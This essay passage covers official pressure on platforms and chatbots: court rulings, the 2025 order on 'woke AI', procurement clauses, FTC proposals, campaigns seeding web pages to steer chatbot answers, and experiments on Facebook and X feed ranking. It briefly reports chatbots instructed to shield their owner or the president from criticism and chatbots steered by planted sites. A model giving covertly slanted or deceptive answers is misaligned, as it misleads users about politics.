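### Three Supreme Court rulings

Missouri and Louisiana sued the federal government in May 2022, and five social media users joined them. In July 2023 a federal judge barred many officials from urging platforms to remove lawful posts. The Supreme Court suspended a narrower version of that order in October. In June 2024 it ruled 6–3 in *Murthy v. Missouri* that none of the plaintiffs had standing to seek such an order.

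To have standing, the plaintiffs needed to show that the government had probably caused their injuries and would probably cause more. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote that the platforms had their own reasons to restrict such posts and had started doing so before many of the contacts. The plaintiffs could not connect particular restrictions to particular officials, and the White House's campaign had largely ended by the time they sued. Justice Samuel Alito wrote in dissent that one plaintiff, a health activist, had shown enough of a connection, and that the officials' conduct was "blatantly unconstitutional".

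The court therefore never decided whether the White House had coerced Facebook. Its reasoning also makes such pressure hard to challenge, because someone whose post disappears rarely knows whether an official asked for its removal. A removal is even harder to trace to a general demand for stricter rules than to a request that names the post.

A month earlier, in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo*, the court unanimously held that officials may criticise a view and urge others to shun it, but may not use threats to make a private company punish or suppress it. The association had accused Maria Vullo, who regulated insurers in New York, of telling the insurance market Lloyd's that she would overlook unrelated violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. To decide whether an official has gone beyond persuasion, judges can consider the official's wording and tone, whether the official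 has power over the company, whether the company took the words as a threat, and whether the official mentioned consequences.

This test gives no obvious answer for the COVID-19 contacts. The White House staff could not fine Facebook themselves, and Facebook turned down some of their requests. But the staff worked for a president who could ask Congress to change a law that Facebook's business depended on, and one of them had mentioned that law in public.

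In *Moody v. NetChoice*, decided in July 2024, the Supreme Court considered two state laws that openly told platforms what they could not remove. In 2021, Florida had barred large platforms from banning political candidates, and Texas had barred them from removing posts because of the views expressed. Both states accused the platforms of silencing conservatives. Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the majority that a platform makes editorial choices, as a newspaper does, when it selects and arranges other people's posts by its own standards, and that a state may not interfere just to get a balance of views it prefers. The court sent both cases back to the lower courts because those courts had not examined everything the laws covered.

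The majority left open whether the same protection applies to a feed that responds only to users' behaviour. In a separate opinion, Barrett considered a platform whose owners tell an AI to remove "hateful" posts and leave it to decide which posts those are. She doubted that a human would then have made an expressive choice. Companies may therefore have a weaker constitutional defence against the government as they hand more control to machines.

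### Arguments over informal pressure

Critics of the contacts argue that a request from the White House always carries some pressure, because the same government enforces competition law and can change the platforms' legal protections. Private pressure also avoids the procedures that restrain a law. People can read a censorship law and challenge it in court, but someone whose post is removed after an official's angry email sees only the company's standard notice.

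The critics can also cite errors. From February to May 2021 Facebook removed claims that the coronavirus was man-made, then allowed them again as scientists and officials took the question more seriously. An authority had closed a question while the evidence was still coming in, which is the danger Mill described. In August 2024 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook's owner Meta, wrote to Congress that the administration had pressed the company for months to censor some COVID-19 content, including humour. He called the pressure wrong but said the decisions had been Meta's own.

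Defenders of government contact with platforms answer that officials have to be able to speak. A surgeon general who believes that a rumour is killing people would be failing at the job by keeping quiet, and a platform cannot judge claims about vaccines or identify a foreign spy agency's fake accounts without outside help. Officials have always complained to newspaper editors, who often ignore them. Platforms are also among the richest companies in the world and have the means to refuse. A ban on contact has drawbacks as well. After the July 2023 order, the State Department cancelled a regular meeting with Facebook about threats to the 2024 election.

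Requiring officials to publish their requests would make both sides' concerns easier to meet. Platforms would still get the information, and anyone who thought a request was a threat or a mistake could object. But publication would not help much against an official who makes threats by telephone, and some warnings about foreign operations have to stay secret for a time.

### The order against "woke AI"

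On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), that limits which LLMs federal agencies may buy. Models must answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory. They must also be neutral and nonpartisan, and not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

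The order gives examples of what it is meant to prevent. One AI model changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's founders in the pictures it made. Another refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but made images celebrating those of other races.

The order's defenders have a reasonable case. Any customer may insist on accurate products, and a civil servant who uses a chatbot to summarise research should not get its maker's politics as well. Outside tests have found a political slant. 林 recounts a June 2026 *Washington Post* test in which Claude Opus 4.8 gave both sides in 47 percent of its answers but never gave only right-leaning arguments. The order also says the government should hesitate to regulate AI models sold to the public, and it lets companies meet the neutrality requirement partly by disclosing their system prompts and test results.

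But the order is one-sided about what counts as ideology. The only dogma it names is DEI, which the president's opponents tend to support. Its definition of DEI includes "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism", which are subjects of academic research as well as political slogans. A cautious developer might make a model avoid these ideas even where the evidence supports them.

#### Turning the order into contracts

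The Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies for the president, issued its guidance on 11 December 2025, three weeks after the order's deadline. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) repeats the two principles but leaves out the words "such as DEI". Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to change their buying procedures and give staff a way to report answers that break the principles. The guidance expires after two years unless the office extends it.

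Every seller has to provide the model's usage policy, a summary of how it works, instructions for users and a way to send complaints. For some uses, such as a chatbot that talks to the public, an agency may ask for more, including system prompts, content filters and tests for political bias. It may also ask what the company changed to satisfy any other government. The answer could reveal that a model follows Chinese censorship rules, but the question also covers changes made to comply with American state laws. The guidance discourages agencies from demanding the model's weights.

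Hickok (2026) objects that the guidance lets sellers evaluate themselves and does little to scrutinise existing contracts. Civil liberties groups, by contrast, worry that officials will have too much power over the companies. Both could be right, because if the rules are vague and officials rarely check compliance, most companies will face little trouble, but an official who wants to punish one of them will have a pretext.

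#### Buying power as a lever

A government can influence the public through the chatbots it buys for its own staff. A company usually sells versions of the same model to agencies, businesses and the public to spread the cost of training. If a contract requires changes in training, the cheapest way to comply may be to change the model for everyone. Companies also want federal business for more than the immediate income. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each offered agencies their chatbots for $1, presumably hoping for larger contracts later.

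In Besley and Prat's model of media capture, whether a government can buy an outlet's silence depends largely on how much it costs to reward the outlet. Software contracts keep that cost low because the government needs the software anyway. But the contracts are public, unlike a bribe, and the Supreme Court has ruled that the government may not use funding to control what recipients say outside the programme it pays for.

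A company can also limit the order's effect by writing a separate system prompt for federal users or disclosing its model's leanings instead of changing them. Eleven months after the order, most of GPT-5.5's answers in the *Post*'s test still leaned left.

#### Where the rules stood in late 2026

The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates many purchases for other agencies, spent much of 2026 writing a standard contract clause. The Business Software Alliance, which represents OpenAI and Microsoft among others, called a draft unworkable. According to 林, the group argued that LLMs produce probable answers and cannot guarantee accurate ones, and asked that the clause require commercially reasonable efforts. A further draft in June drew more than 75 comments. The GSA issued the final text at the end of September, and it gives the industry much of what it wanted (Will, 2026, *GSA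 issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*).

| Subject | The July 2025 order | The GSA's final clause |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The model must be truthful | The contractor must make "reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity |
| Ideology | No deliberate partisan judgements, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them | No such ban, but the government may test for "unsolicited ideological content" |
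| Stopping use | After a reasonable time to fix the problem | At any time |
| Cost of removing the model | The seller pays | The seller pays up to 25 percent of the value of the order concerned |

The General Services Administration's (GSA) AI contract clause took effect on 19 October 2026. It overrides a contractor's own policies where the two conflict, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). Companies must also report within seven days any change that substantially increases a model's bias.

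Many critics were relieved. In Will (2026), *'Hallelujah'*, Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology says the shorter version leaves less room for political abuse, though an official could still try to coerce a company. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, asks what "unsolicited ideological content" means. An agency's right to suspend a model at any time may matter more than the definition, because the agency could use it without first proving that the company broke a rule.

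The Pentagon followed the order more closely. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that, in a memo of 20 October, the Pentagon gave its buyers template contract language for enforcing both principles and told them that compliance was mandatory. In late 2026 a company could therefore face different political terms from two parts of the government.

The government also runs its own chatbot, which Trump launched on America.gov on 29 September 2026. CNN's fact-checker Daniel Dale soon found that it appeared to have stopped correcting the president's false claims, according to Raw Story's *Trump chatbot reprogrammed to stop contradicting his lies* (2026). If officials changed it, the change did for the president what an instruction in Grok's prompt had briefly done for Musk. Under the 2025 guidance, agencies need only consider whether the two principles should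 apply to models they develop themselves.

### Demands about the chatbots that the public uses

In July 2025, two weeks before the order, Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta about their chatbots' opinions of Trump. Someone had asked chatbots to rank the last five presidents on antisemitism, and several had put Trump last. Bailey suggested that this might be consumer fraud and demanded internal records on how the companies chose their chatbots' answers. He included Microsoft even though its chatbot had declined to give a ranking. Bailey left for a senior post at the FBI that September.

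A ranking of presidents is an opinion, so it is hard to see how a state could prove it false. But a company has to spend time and pay lawyers to answer such a letter even if the state never sues, and it can avoid another letter by having its chatbot refuse questions about the president. Some other official demands have much more to do with ordinary consumer protection. *OpenAI Investigated by State Attorneys General* (Goddard, 2026) reports that in June 2026 a coalition of state attorneys general sent OpenAI a subpoena about advertising, health data, children and its models' tendency to flatter users.

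On 1 July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, made an argument similar to Bailey's. It proposed a policy under which companies may be breaking the law against deceptive business practices if their chatbots' answers reflect "ideological objectives", Rozen and Godoy (2026) report in *US FTC says AI bias safeguards may run afoul of consumer law*. The FTC reasons that consumers expect accurate answers, so a company that secretly steers them towards something else is deceiving them. The policy's main target was a Colorado law against discrimination by AI systems. Trump had told the agency the previous December to address state laws that make companies alter truthful output, according to the FTC (2026).

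The theory is somewhat persuasive when a company hides what it is doing. The instruction that shielded Musk from criticism in Grok 3, a model sold as truth-seeking, looks more like deception than a company's attempt to obey an anti-discrimination law does. A company might avoid a deception charge by being honest about its model's aims, according to the FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). A rule requiring only such disclosure would help users without dictating a chatbot's answers.

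As proposed, though, the policy requires the agency to decide which answers are accurate and which are ideological. Noble and Tsukayama (2026), in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, object that the government may not decide what counts as true. Fentonmiller (2026), in *The FTC's National Nanny Returns*, points out that the proposal does not identify a single deceived consumer. The NCLC's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* disputes the premise that correcting a model's bias makes it less accurate. The public comment period closed on 31 July, and the agency does not appear to have adopted a final version.

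#### Whether a chatbot's answers are protected speech

If the Constitution protects a chatbot's answers as it protects a newspaper's articles, most government demands about political slant would fail in court. Fentonmiller argues that it does, because the Supreme Court gave video games full protection in 2011 and said that the basic principles of free speech do not change with the medium. The ACLU (2026), a civil liberties organisation, takes the more cautious view that only some uses of AI models are protected speech or editorial activity.

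The best-known ruling so far went against Character.AI, which was sued by the mother of a 14-year-old boy who had killed himself after long conversations with one of its chatbots. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, said she was not prepared, at that early stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech, though she let the company argue that its users had a right to receive it. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so the case produced no ruling from a higher court.

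The case did not involve politics, and a judge might treat an answer about a tax bill differently. *Moody* suggests that a company would have a stronger claim if people wrote rules for political answers and trained the model to follow them than if the model's leaning came from training text that nobody had chosen for its politics. Officials could then have more freedom to interfere with a chatbot's political leaning when the company did not intend it.

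### How quickly the checks worked

The table shows how long several checks on official pressure took.

| Check | Result | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Court challenge to Florida's platform law | A judge blocked most of it before it took effect | About 5 weeks |
| Public comments on the GSA's clause | The GSA dropped the ban on ideological judgements | About 6 months |
| Missouri and Louisiana's lawsuit | No decision on whether officials had coerced platforms | 25 months |
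| Presidential election | A new administration, almost 4 years after the COVID-19 contacts began | Almost 4 years |
| The NRA's lawsuit against Vullo | A Supreme Court ruling against coercion | 6 years |

The checks that worked quickly dealt with published texts. Florida's law and the GSA's drafts were public, so opponents could act before the rules took effect. The White House's emails to Facebook became public only after the states sued and a court ordered officials to hand them over. By then the vaccination campaign that had prompted the emails was largely over. Vullo's case shows that even a clear victory can come too late to deter anyone, since an appeal court held in 2025 that she did not have to pay damages because the law had not been clear enough in 2018.

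The 2024 election replaced the officials whom Missouri had sued and changed which speech the government objected to, but officials kept asking companies to remove such speech. On his first day back in office, in January 2025, Trump signed an order against federal censorship of Americans' speech. That October his attorney general, Pam Bondi, demanded that Apple remove ICEBlock, an app that people used to report sightings of immigration agents. She said the app put agents in danger, and Apple removed it the same day.

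A company can refuse a government demand without waiting for a judge or an election. Anthropic refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models, and 林 recounts that Trump then called it a radical left-wing, woke company and ordered agencies to stop using its technology. The Pentagon listed it as a supply chain risk. Anthropic sued, and Trump later said he no longer considered it a threat to national security. The dispute was about military uses, not political answers, but it showed other companies what might happen if they refused. It also shows how easily officials can call a company "woke" during a dispute about something else.

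American companies have far more room to refuse government demands than companies in China, where a chatbot needs the regulator's approval before the public can use it. An American company can sue the government, publish its demands and keep selling to everyone else. These protections help users only if companies are willing to use them, and a company with large federal contracts has less reason to.

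### Candidates who write for chatbots

Politicians can also influence a chatbot without contacting the company that runs it. Many chatbots search the web before answering questions about current events, so a candidate can change an answer by changing the pages they find. Dustin Lloyd, a Democrat running for Missouri's legislature, did this by adding questions and answers about himself to his campaign website, according to The New York Times' *US politicians are trying to change what chatbots say about them* (2026). One chatbot had recommended his primary opponent for her focus on small businesses but then favoured him, though a single change like this could be partly due to chance.

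Lloyd followed advice from CampSight, a tool that the progressive group Run for Something launched in June 2026. Its advice to candidates is to improve their websites and their entries on reference sites, and even to start discussions on Reddit. Jordan Haines, the group's technology chief, says in Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026) that candidates have an "immense amount of control" over chatbots' answers about them. But the scholar Beth Simone Noveck told The New York Times that models change too unpredictably for anyone to control the process reliably. Run for Something has an interest in promoting CampSight, but one experiment supports part of Haines's claim. Caucus AI, a company that studies chatbots for campaigns, found that new text on Wikipedia appeared in a chatbot's answer after about 12 minutes.

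Candidates have good reasons to pay attention to what chatbots say. Before Scotland's election in May 2026, the think tank Demos found errors in more than a third of chatbots' answers about the vote, including invented candidates and scandals. A politician who publishes an accurate page in response is correcting the record, and rivals can do the same.

Larger efforts to influence chatbots are harder to defend as correcting errors. *Visigent Proposal Targets AI Chatbot Answers in Massachusetts Race* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the firm Visigent proposed creating hundreds of policy pages to shape chatbots' answers about Mike Minogue, a Republican candidate in Massachusetts. Reuters, which revealed the plan, did not establish that the campaign adopted it. In October the *Washington Post* found that ChatGPT cited one obscure website, the Ballot Brief, in 22 percent of its answers about the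 election, and that Microsoft's Copilot cited it in 75 percent. *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude* (Werdmuller, 2026) recounts that one man, Ben Torres Ezrick, controls the site and built it with AI to influence chatbots. Claude at first relied on established non-profit voter guides, but often linked to the Ballot Brief in a second round of tests.

These figures show that an outsider with very little money can take some control over a chatbot's answers from the company that runs it. They count only citations, and a voter may ignore the answer or check it elsewhere. The method is similar to what Chinese state media did by accident, but it works through search instead of training. It therefore takes minutes instead of years, and it stops working when the chatbot stops finding the page. It also leaves a trace where the chatbot lists its sources, which is how the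 *Post* could count the citations.

An incumbent government could use the same method on a larger scale, since it runs many websites. It would not have to threaten a company, so the rule in *Vullo* would not apply, and the Constitution generally allows a government to publish its own opinions. Voters could still remove that government at the next election, but they would first have to notice that the chatbot's neutral summary came from a government page.

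## Ranking algorithms on Facebook and X

Social media feeds provide the longest record of automated control. Software picks the posts in these feeds to meet a target that the company sets. Before companies introduced this software, users saw posts from the accounts they followed, newest first. Researchers use that chronological feed as a baseline to measure the effects of ranking. Ranking had no detectable effect on people's politics in Facebook's own experiments, but an experiment on X published in 2026 found an effect that the Facebook experiments were not designed to detect.

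### How a feed scores posts

Twitter, now X, published much of its ranking code on 31 March 2023. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, explained it in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. The feed works in five steps.

1. The software gathers posts the user might see, some from accounts the user follows and some from elsewhere on the platform.
2. A model trained on people's past behaviour estimates how likely this user is to like, repost or reply to each post.
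3. The software multiplies each probability by a weight that the company has chosen and adds up the results.
4. It puts the posts with the highest scores at the top of the feed.
5. The user's reactions become new data for training the model.

In the 2023 formula, a like counted half as much as a repost, and a reply counted 27 times as much as a like. NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics noted that replies were the most important signal. The table applies these weights to two invented posts and omits the formula's other terms.

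| Predicted reaction | Weight | Holiday photo | Insult to a politician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 10% | 3% |
| Repost | 1 | 1% | 1% |
| Reply | 13.5 | 0.2% | 2% |
| **Score** | | **0.087** | **0.295** |

The insult scores more than three times as high, although fewer people would like it, because an angry reply counts as much as a friendly one. The formula has no term for politics or anger. The real formula also sharply lowered a post's score if the user seemed likely to mark it as unwanted, which would lower the ranking of some insults.

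X released a newer version of its code on 20 January 2026, PPC Land reported. A model based on Grok now predicts the reactions, and according to xAI, engineers have removed every hand-written feature that guided the ranking. The final score is still a weighted sum.

Narayanan points out that when Twitter, now X, published its ranking code in 2023, it left out the trained models and the data behind them, because sharing these would have violated users' privacy. Outsiders could see what the company was aiming for but could not run the system to find out which posts it promoted.

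### Facebook's 2018 change of target

In January 2018, Mark Zuckerberg announced a new target for Facebook's main feed, "meaningful social interactions" between friends and family. He cited research suggesting that passively watching videos was worse for people's well-being than interacting with others, and he expected the change to reduce the time people spent on Facebook. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, found a second motive in the company's internal documents. Comments, likes and reshares had declined during 2017, and staff feared users would eventually leave.

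Facebook's new point system gave a like one point, an emoji reaction five, and a substantial comment 30. The change worked by the company's own measures. People spent less time on Facebook, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but comments fell more slowly. In tests that August, the number of daily users mostly improved.

The change also rewarded posts that started arguments. That autumn, Jonah Peretti, head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that divisive posts were spreading while news videos and articles about animals struggled. One BuzzFeed list of things that "almost all white people" are guilty of saying had drawn 16,000 comments, many from people arguing about race. Peretti wrote that BuzzFeed's staff felt pressure to make bad content or fall behind.

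Political parties also adapted to the new ranking. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80 percent negative because of it. Spanish parties told Facebook's researchers that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement, and some European parties said they had changed their policy positions to do better on the platform.

Parties that run negative campaigns have a reason to blame someone else, and BuzzFeed depended on Facebook for traffic. But the Polish complaint has some independent support from an analysis for The Washington Post (2021), which found that negative messages from Poland's main parties became more likely to attract many shares after 2018. In the United States, Republican groups did better on Facebook from late 2018 even though Democratic parties posted more often, according to Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change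 in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say*. The researchers could not tell whether the new ranking was the cause without seeing the algorithm, and none of this evidence measures what voters came to believe.

Nobody at Facebook seems to have wanted Polish politics to become nastier, so the effect began as automated control. That changed after staff told the company's leaders about it and proposed remedies. In spring 2020, Facebook stopped boosting posts about politics and health for the comments and reshares they were expected to gather as they spread from user to user. Tests had shown that this reduced false content. When Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, proposed extending the change to other subjects, Zuckerberg, the company's head, was open to testing it. But according to Stepanov's memo, the company would not launch it if it noticeably reduced the interactions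 that Facebook was trying to increase. From then on, Zuckerberg was choosing to keep the boost for those subjects.

#### The company's reply

Facebook spokesman Andy Stone defended the change, saying that it was not the source of the world's divisions and that research showed those divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said that any algorithm risks promoting some harmful content and that the company had a team to reduce it. Nick Clegg, then the company's head of global affairs, replied to the newspaper's whole series in *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong* (Clegg, 2021). He denied that Facebook ignored inconvenient research, accused the reporters of quoting selectively, and argued that some proposed fixes have drawbacks that outweigh their benefits.

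Clegg's point about costs is fair, since no company can adopt every idea its researchers suggest. But Stone replied to a much stronger claim than the documents support. Facebook's researchers had concluded that the ranking made political posts angrier, which could be true even if most political division has other causes.

### The Meta experiments during the 2020 election

Facebook's owner, Meta, ran a series of experiments with outside academics around the 2020 American election to find out whether ranking influences users' own views. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) describes their methods and results. In the best-known experiment, researchers led by Andy Guess of Princeton gave randomly chosen users of Facebook and Instagram a chronological feed from 24 September to 23 December, while a control group kept the ranked one.

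With the chronological feed, the share of Facebook content from sources that Meta considered untrustworthy rose by more than two-thirds, while uncivil content fell by almost half. Users also spent much less time on both platforms, and some moved to TikTok or YouTube. But the researchers detected no change in users' views on political issues, knowledge of the news, political participation or affective polarisation, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards its rival.

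Two related experiments on Facebook also changed people's feeds without measurably changing their attitudes. One removed all reshared posts, which reduced the amount of political news and content from untrustworthy sources that people saw. The other reduced posts from like-minded friends, pages and groups by about a third.

These experiments were large enough to detect very small changes in polarisation, of about 0.03 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much people typically differ from the average). Their results are good evidence that a few months of Facebook's ranking does not strongly change an individual's opinions. They do not rule out slower effects, or effects on people who had never used a ranked feed before.

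They also could not have detected the effect the Polish parties described. If ranking led politicians to post more attacks, a user who switched to a chronological feed would still see them, because the politicians would still be writing for everyone else's ranked feeds. To measure that effect, researchers would have to change the ranking for a whole country or many connected users at once.

#### The dispute over emergency measures

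Facebook's ranking also changed during the experiment. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, pointed out that Meta had introduced 63 emergency changes, which it called "break-glass" measures, to limit false claims of voter fraud. Guess and colleagues had not reported them. The control group therefore used an unusually cautious version of the feed for part of the study.

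In a separate Meta dataset, Bagchi and colleagues found that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24 percent between the election and early March 2021. Guess and colleagues had reported that untrustworthy content was 40.9 percent less common in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. If the emergency measures caused the whole 24 percent drop and applied throughout the experiment, the normal ranked feed would still have had about 22 percent less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed. This calculation is rough, because the two teams defined untrustworthy sources differently and a surge in false election claims may have hidden part of the measures' effect. But it suggests the dispute weakens the finding about untrustworthy content without reversing it.

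The measures could also have affected the result on attitudes. If Facebook's usual ranking promotes more inflammatory posts than the emergency version did, comparing it with a chronological feed might have revealed a larger difference. According to Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation*, Guess and colleagues replied that they had always compared the chronological feed with the ranking in use at the time, and that their conclusions stand. The editor of *Science*, which had published the study, decided that the study did not need a correction, according to Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*. Meta said it had been open with the researchers about the measures. Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, said that Facebook had announced them publicly but that the researchers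 had not discussed them much.

Facebook's "break glass" measures show how much control the company has over its ranking. *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* (Jackson, 2024) describes 12 of them, drawing on a leaked congressional memo that Jackson co-wrote. One moved posts further down the feed the more likely Facebook's software rated them to be hate speech or to incite violence. Another demoted posts with phrases linked to voter fraud claims. Facebook ended that measure on 30 November 2020, restored it after the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, and ended it again later that month. Users had no say in any of these decisions, and the public still does not know the exact effects and dates of most of the 63 measures.

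### Switching X's algorithm on and off

The Meta experiment switched off ranking for people who already had a ranked feed. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested switching ranking on as well as off, without help from X. In the summer of 2023, X let users choose between a ranked "For you" feed and a chronological "Following" feed. The researchers recruited active American users through the polling company YouGov and randomly assigned each to one feed for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who completed the study, 3,759 had previously used the ranked feed and 1,206 the chronological one.

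The table shows the differences, in percentage points, between people who switched feeds and people who started on the same feed and stayed.

| Outcome | Ranking switched on | Ranking switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2* | −1.6 |
| Gave priority to issues that Republicans stress, such as immigration and crime | +4.7* | +0.9 |
| Considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5* | −1.0 |
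| Lacked a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4* | −0.8 |
| Followed a conservative account | +3.7* | +0.2 |
| Followed a political activist's account | +2.3 | −0.7 |

*\* Statistically significant at the 5 percent level.*

Switching the ranking on moved people's views in a conservative direction, but switching it off had little or no effect. For example, about 20 percent of those who stayed on the chronological feed considered the investigations into Trump unacceptable, compared with 25 percent of those who switched to the ranked feed. The true difference on that question could plausibly be anywhere from 0.8 to 10.2 percentage points. When the researchers combined all the questions about policies and current events, the shift was 0.12 standard deviations, with a plausible range of 0.04 to 0.21.

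The effect came mainly from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed. As in the Meta experiment, neither switch changed affective polarisation, and people kept identifying with the same party.

#### Why the effect may last

Some participants installed a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each version of their feed. Conservative posts made up 17.1 percent of the ranked feed and 14.6 percent of the chronological one. Liberal posts were more common in both, but ranking raised their share only from 32 to 33 percent. The biggest political change was in who wrote the posts, as ranking cut news organisations' share from 27 to 11 percent and raised activists' from 22 to 27 percent.

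The researchers also recorded which accounts 2,387 participants followed. People who switched to the ranked feed became more likely to follow conservative activists, but those who switched it off did not unfollow them. A chronological feed shows posts from accounts the user follows, so it can keep showing accounts the user first found through the algorithm. The researchers checked this by comparing the chronological feeds that participants saw, or would have seen with that setting, at the end of the study. The share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher in the feeds of people who had switched to ranking than in the feeds of people who had never switched.

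This could also explain why the Meta experiment found no effect. Its participants had used ranked feeds for years, and when the ranking was removed they kept the friends, pages and groups they had chosen in that time. By the test of reversibility, a setting that lets users turn ranking off is therefore a weaker safeguard than it appears.

The evidence that the effect lasts is indirect, though, because it compares people who switched ranking on with a different group who switched it off. The groups also differed from the start, as people who had chosen the chronological feed were slightly older, better educated and more interested in news. Adjusting for such differences did not change the results, but someone who changes a default setting might also react differently to new posts. A follow-up could settle this by switching chronological users to the ranked feed for seven weeks, switching them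 back, and surveying them again months later.

### Whether the effect belongs to the machine or the owner

Gauthier and colleagues cite an earlier study which found that Twitter's ranking already favoured right-wing content before Elon Musk bought the company, so his politics may not explain the conservative shift. Musk had owned X for more than six months when the experiment began, but did not endorse Trump until a year later. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University in Rome, told Science Media Centre Spain in *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026) that the shift could be a by-product of ranking for attention. On this view, the algorithm promotes whatever gets reactions, and in America in 2023 that content happened to be more conservative.

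The ranking also included rules unrelated to predicting reactions. Narayanan found that the code published in 2023 multiplied the scores of posts from paying subscribers by two to four. If subscribers leaned to the right, this rule would have promoted conservative posts without mentioning politics, though the experiment did not test that. The code also labelled some authors by party. According to FOSS Post's *Twitter Open Sources Its Recommendation Algorithm*, it was unclear whether these labels affected the ranking, and the company's developers soon removed them.

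Several kinds of evidence could separate the two explanations:

- **Reruns of the ranking.** Researchers could rank the same posts with and without the company's special rules. If the conservative advantage survived without those rules, it would probably come from predicting reactions.
- **Comparisons between countries.** If ranking for reactions is the cause, the feed should favour whichever side attracts more of them in each country. An owner's political preference would be more likely to help the same side everywhere.
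- **Timing.** A sudden change in the political balance of feeds, without a change in what users post or like, would suggest that someone had altered the ranking.
- **Internal records.** These could show whether managers had measured the political effect and what they decided to do about it.

Outsiders can compare countries and watch for sudden changes, but they need the company's cooperation or a legal order to rerun the full system or read its records. Bagchi and colleagues think the European Union's Digital Services Act could help researchers run independent audits if regulators enforce it properly. X's move to a single Grok-based model makes auditing harder, because a slant could now come from the model's training, as it can with a chatbot.

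The answer could also matter in court, because *Moody v. NetChoice* left open whether a feed that responds only to users' behaviour has the same protection as a company's editorial choices.

Responsibility for an algorithm's effects can also pass from the machine to its owner over time, as it did at Facebook by 2020. An estimate of the political effect of X's algorithm has been public since February 2026. If the effect persists and X doesn't change the ranking, the people who run the company are choosing to let it continue.

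### Reranking feeds to reduce hostility

Researchers have also tested rankings designed to make people less hostile to the other party. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used a browser extension to reorder the X feeds of 1,256 Democrats and Republicans before the 2024 election. An LLM checked each political post for eight attitudes, including hatred of the other party and support for political violence. The extension moved posts that expressed at least four of these attitudes down the feed for one group and added more such posts for another.

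After a week, people who saw fewer of these posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party, on a scale from 0 to 100, than people with unaltered feeds. People who saw more of them felt 2.5 degrees colder. By comparison, Americans' feelings towards the other party have cooled by about that much every three to four years. The hostile posts also made people angrier and sadder while they were reading, but these emotions had faded by the end of the study. Neither change to the feed had a detectable effect on how much people used X.

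*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative feeds on Facebook, X and Reddit around the 2024 election. It assigned 9,386 people to one of these or to their usual feeds for up to six months. Two of the alternatives promoted constructive posts, and one of those also demoted insults and outrage. Two others replaced some political content with posts that challenged party stereotypes or that an LLM predicted both Democrats and Republicans would value. The fifth added articles from 95 news sources across the political spectrum.

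On average, these feeds reduced the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards its rival by 1.5 points out of 100, partly because people felt cooler towards their own party. Of the five alternatives, only the feed that added news and the one that demoted outrage had a statistically significant effect on their own. None improved people's knowledge of the news, and support for political violence did not detectably change.

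The commercial cost was small. People spent 0.37 minutes less a day on Facebook and 0.2 minutes less on Reddit, but 0.32 minutes more on X. They also reported slightly worse experiences, mainly with the added news and posts that challenged stereotypes. Companies may therefore have more freedom to reduce hostility than Zuckerberg's concern about lost interactions suggests, though small losses per user add up across billions of people.

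Both experiments could change feeds only on computers, and most people use social media on their phones. They also did not change politicians' incentives. Stray and colleagues expect a larger effect if a platform adopted such a ranking for everyone, because politicians and publishers would have a reason to write less hostile posts. This is plausible, since Facebook's 2018 change seems to have led Polish parties to write more hostile posts, but nobody has tested it.

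Someone still has to decide what counts as hostile in order to make a feed less hostile. One of the eight attitudes in Piccardi and colleagues' test was opposition to bipartisan cooperation, a view that a voter might hold for good reasons. Mill would have worried about an algorithm that moved such views far down the feed, even if the posts stayed online. X already ranks the notes that users attach to misleading posts by whether people who usually disagree with each other find them helpful, which leaves less to the company's judgement.

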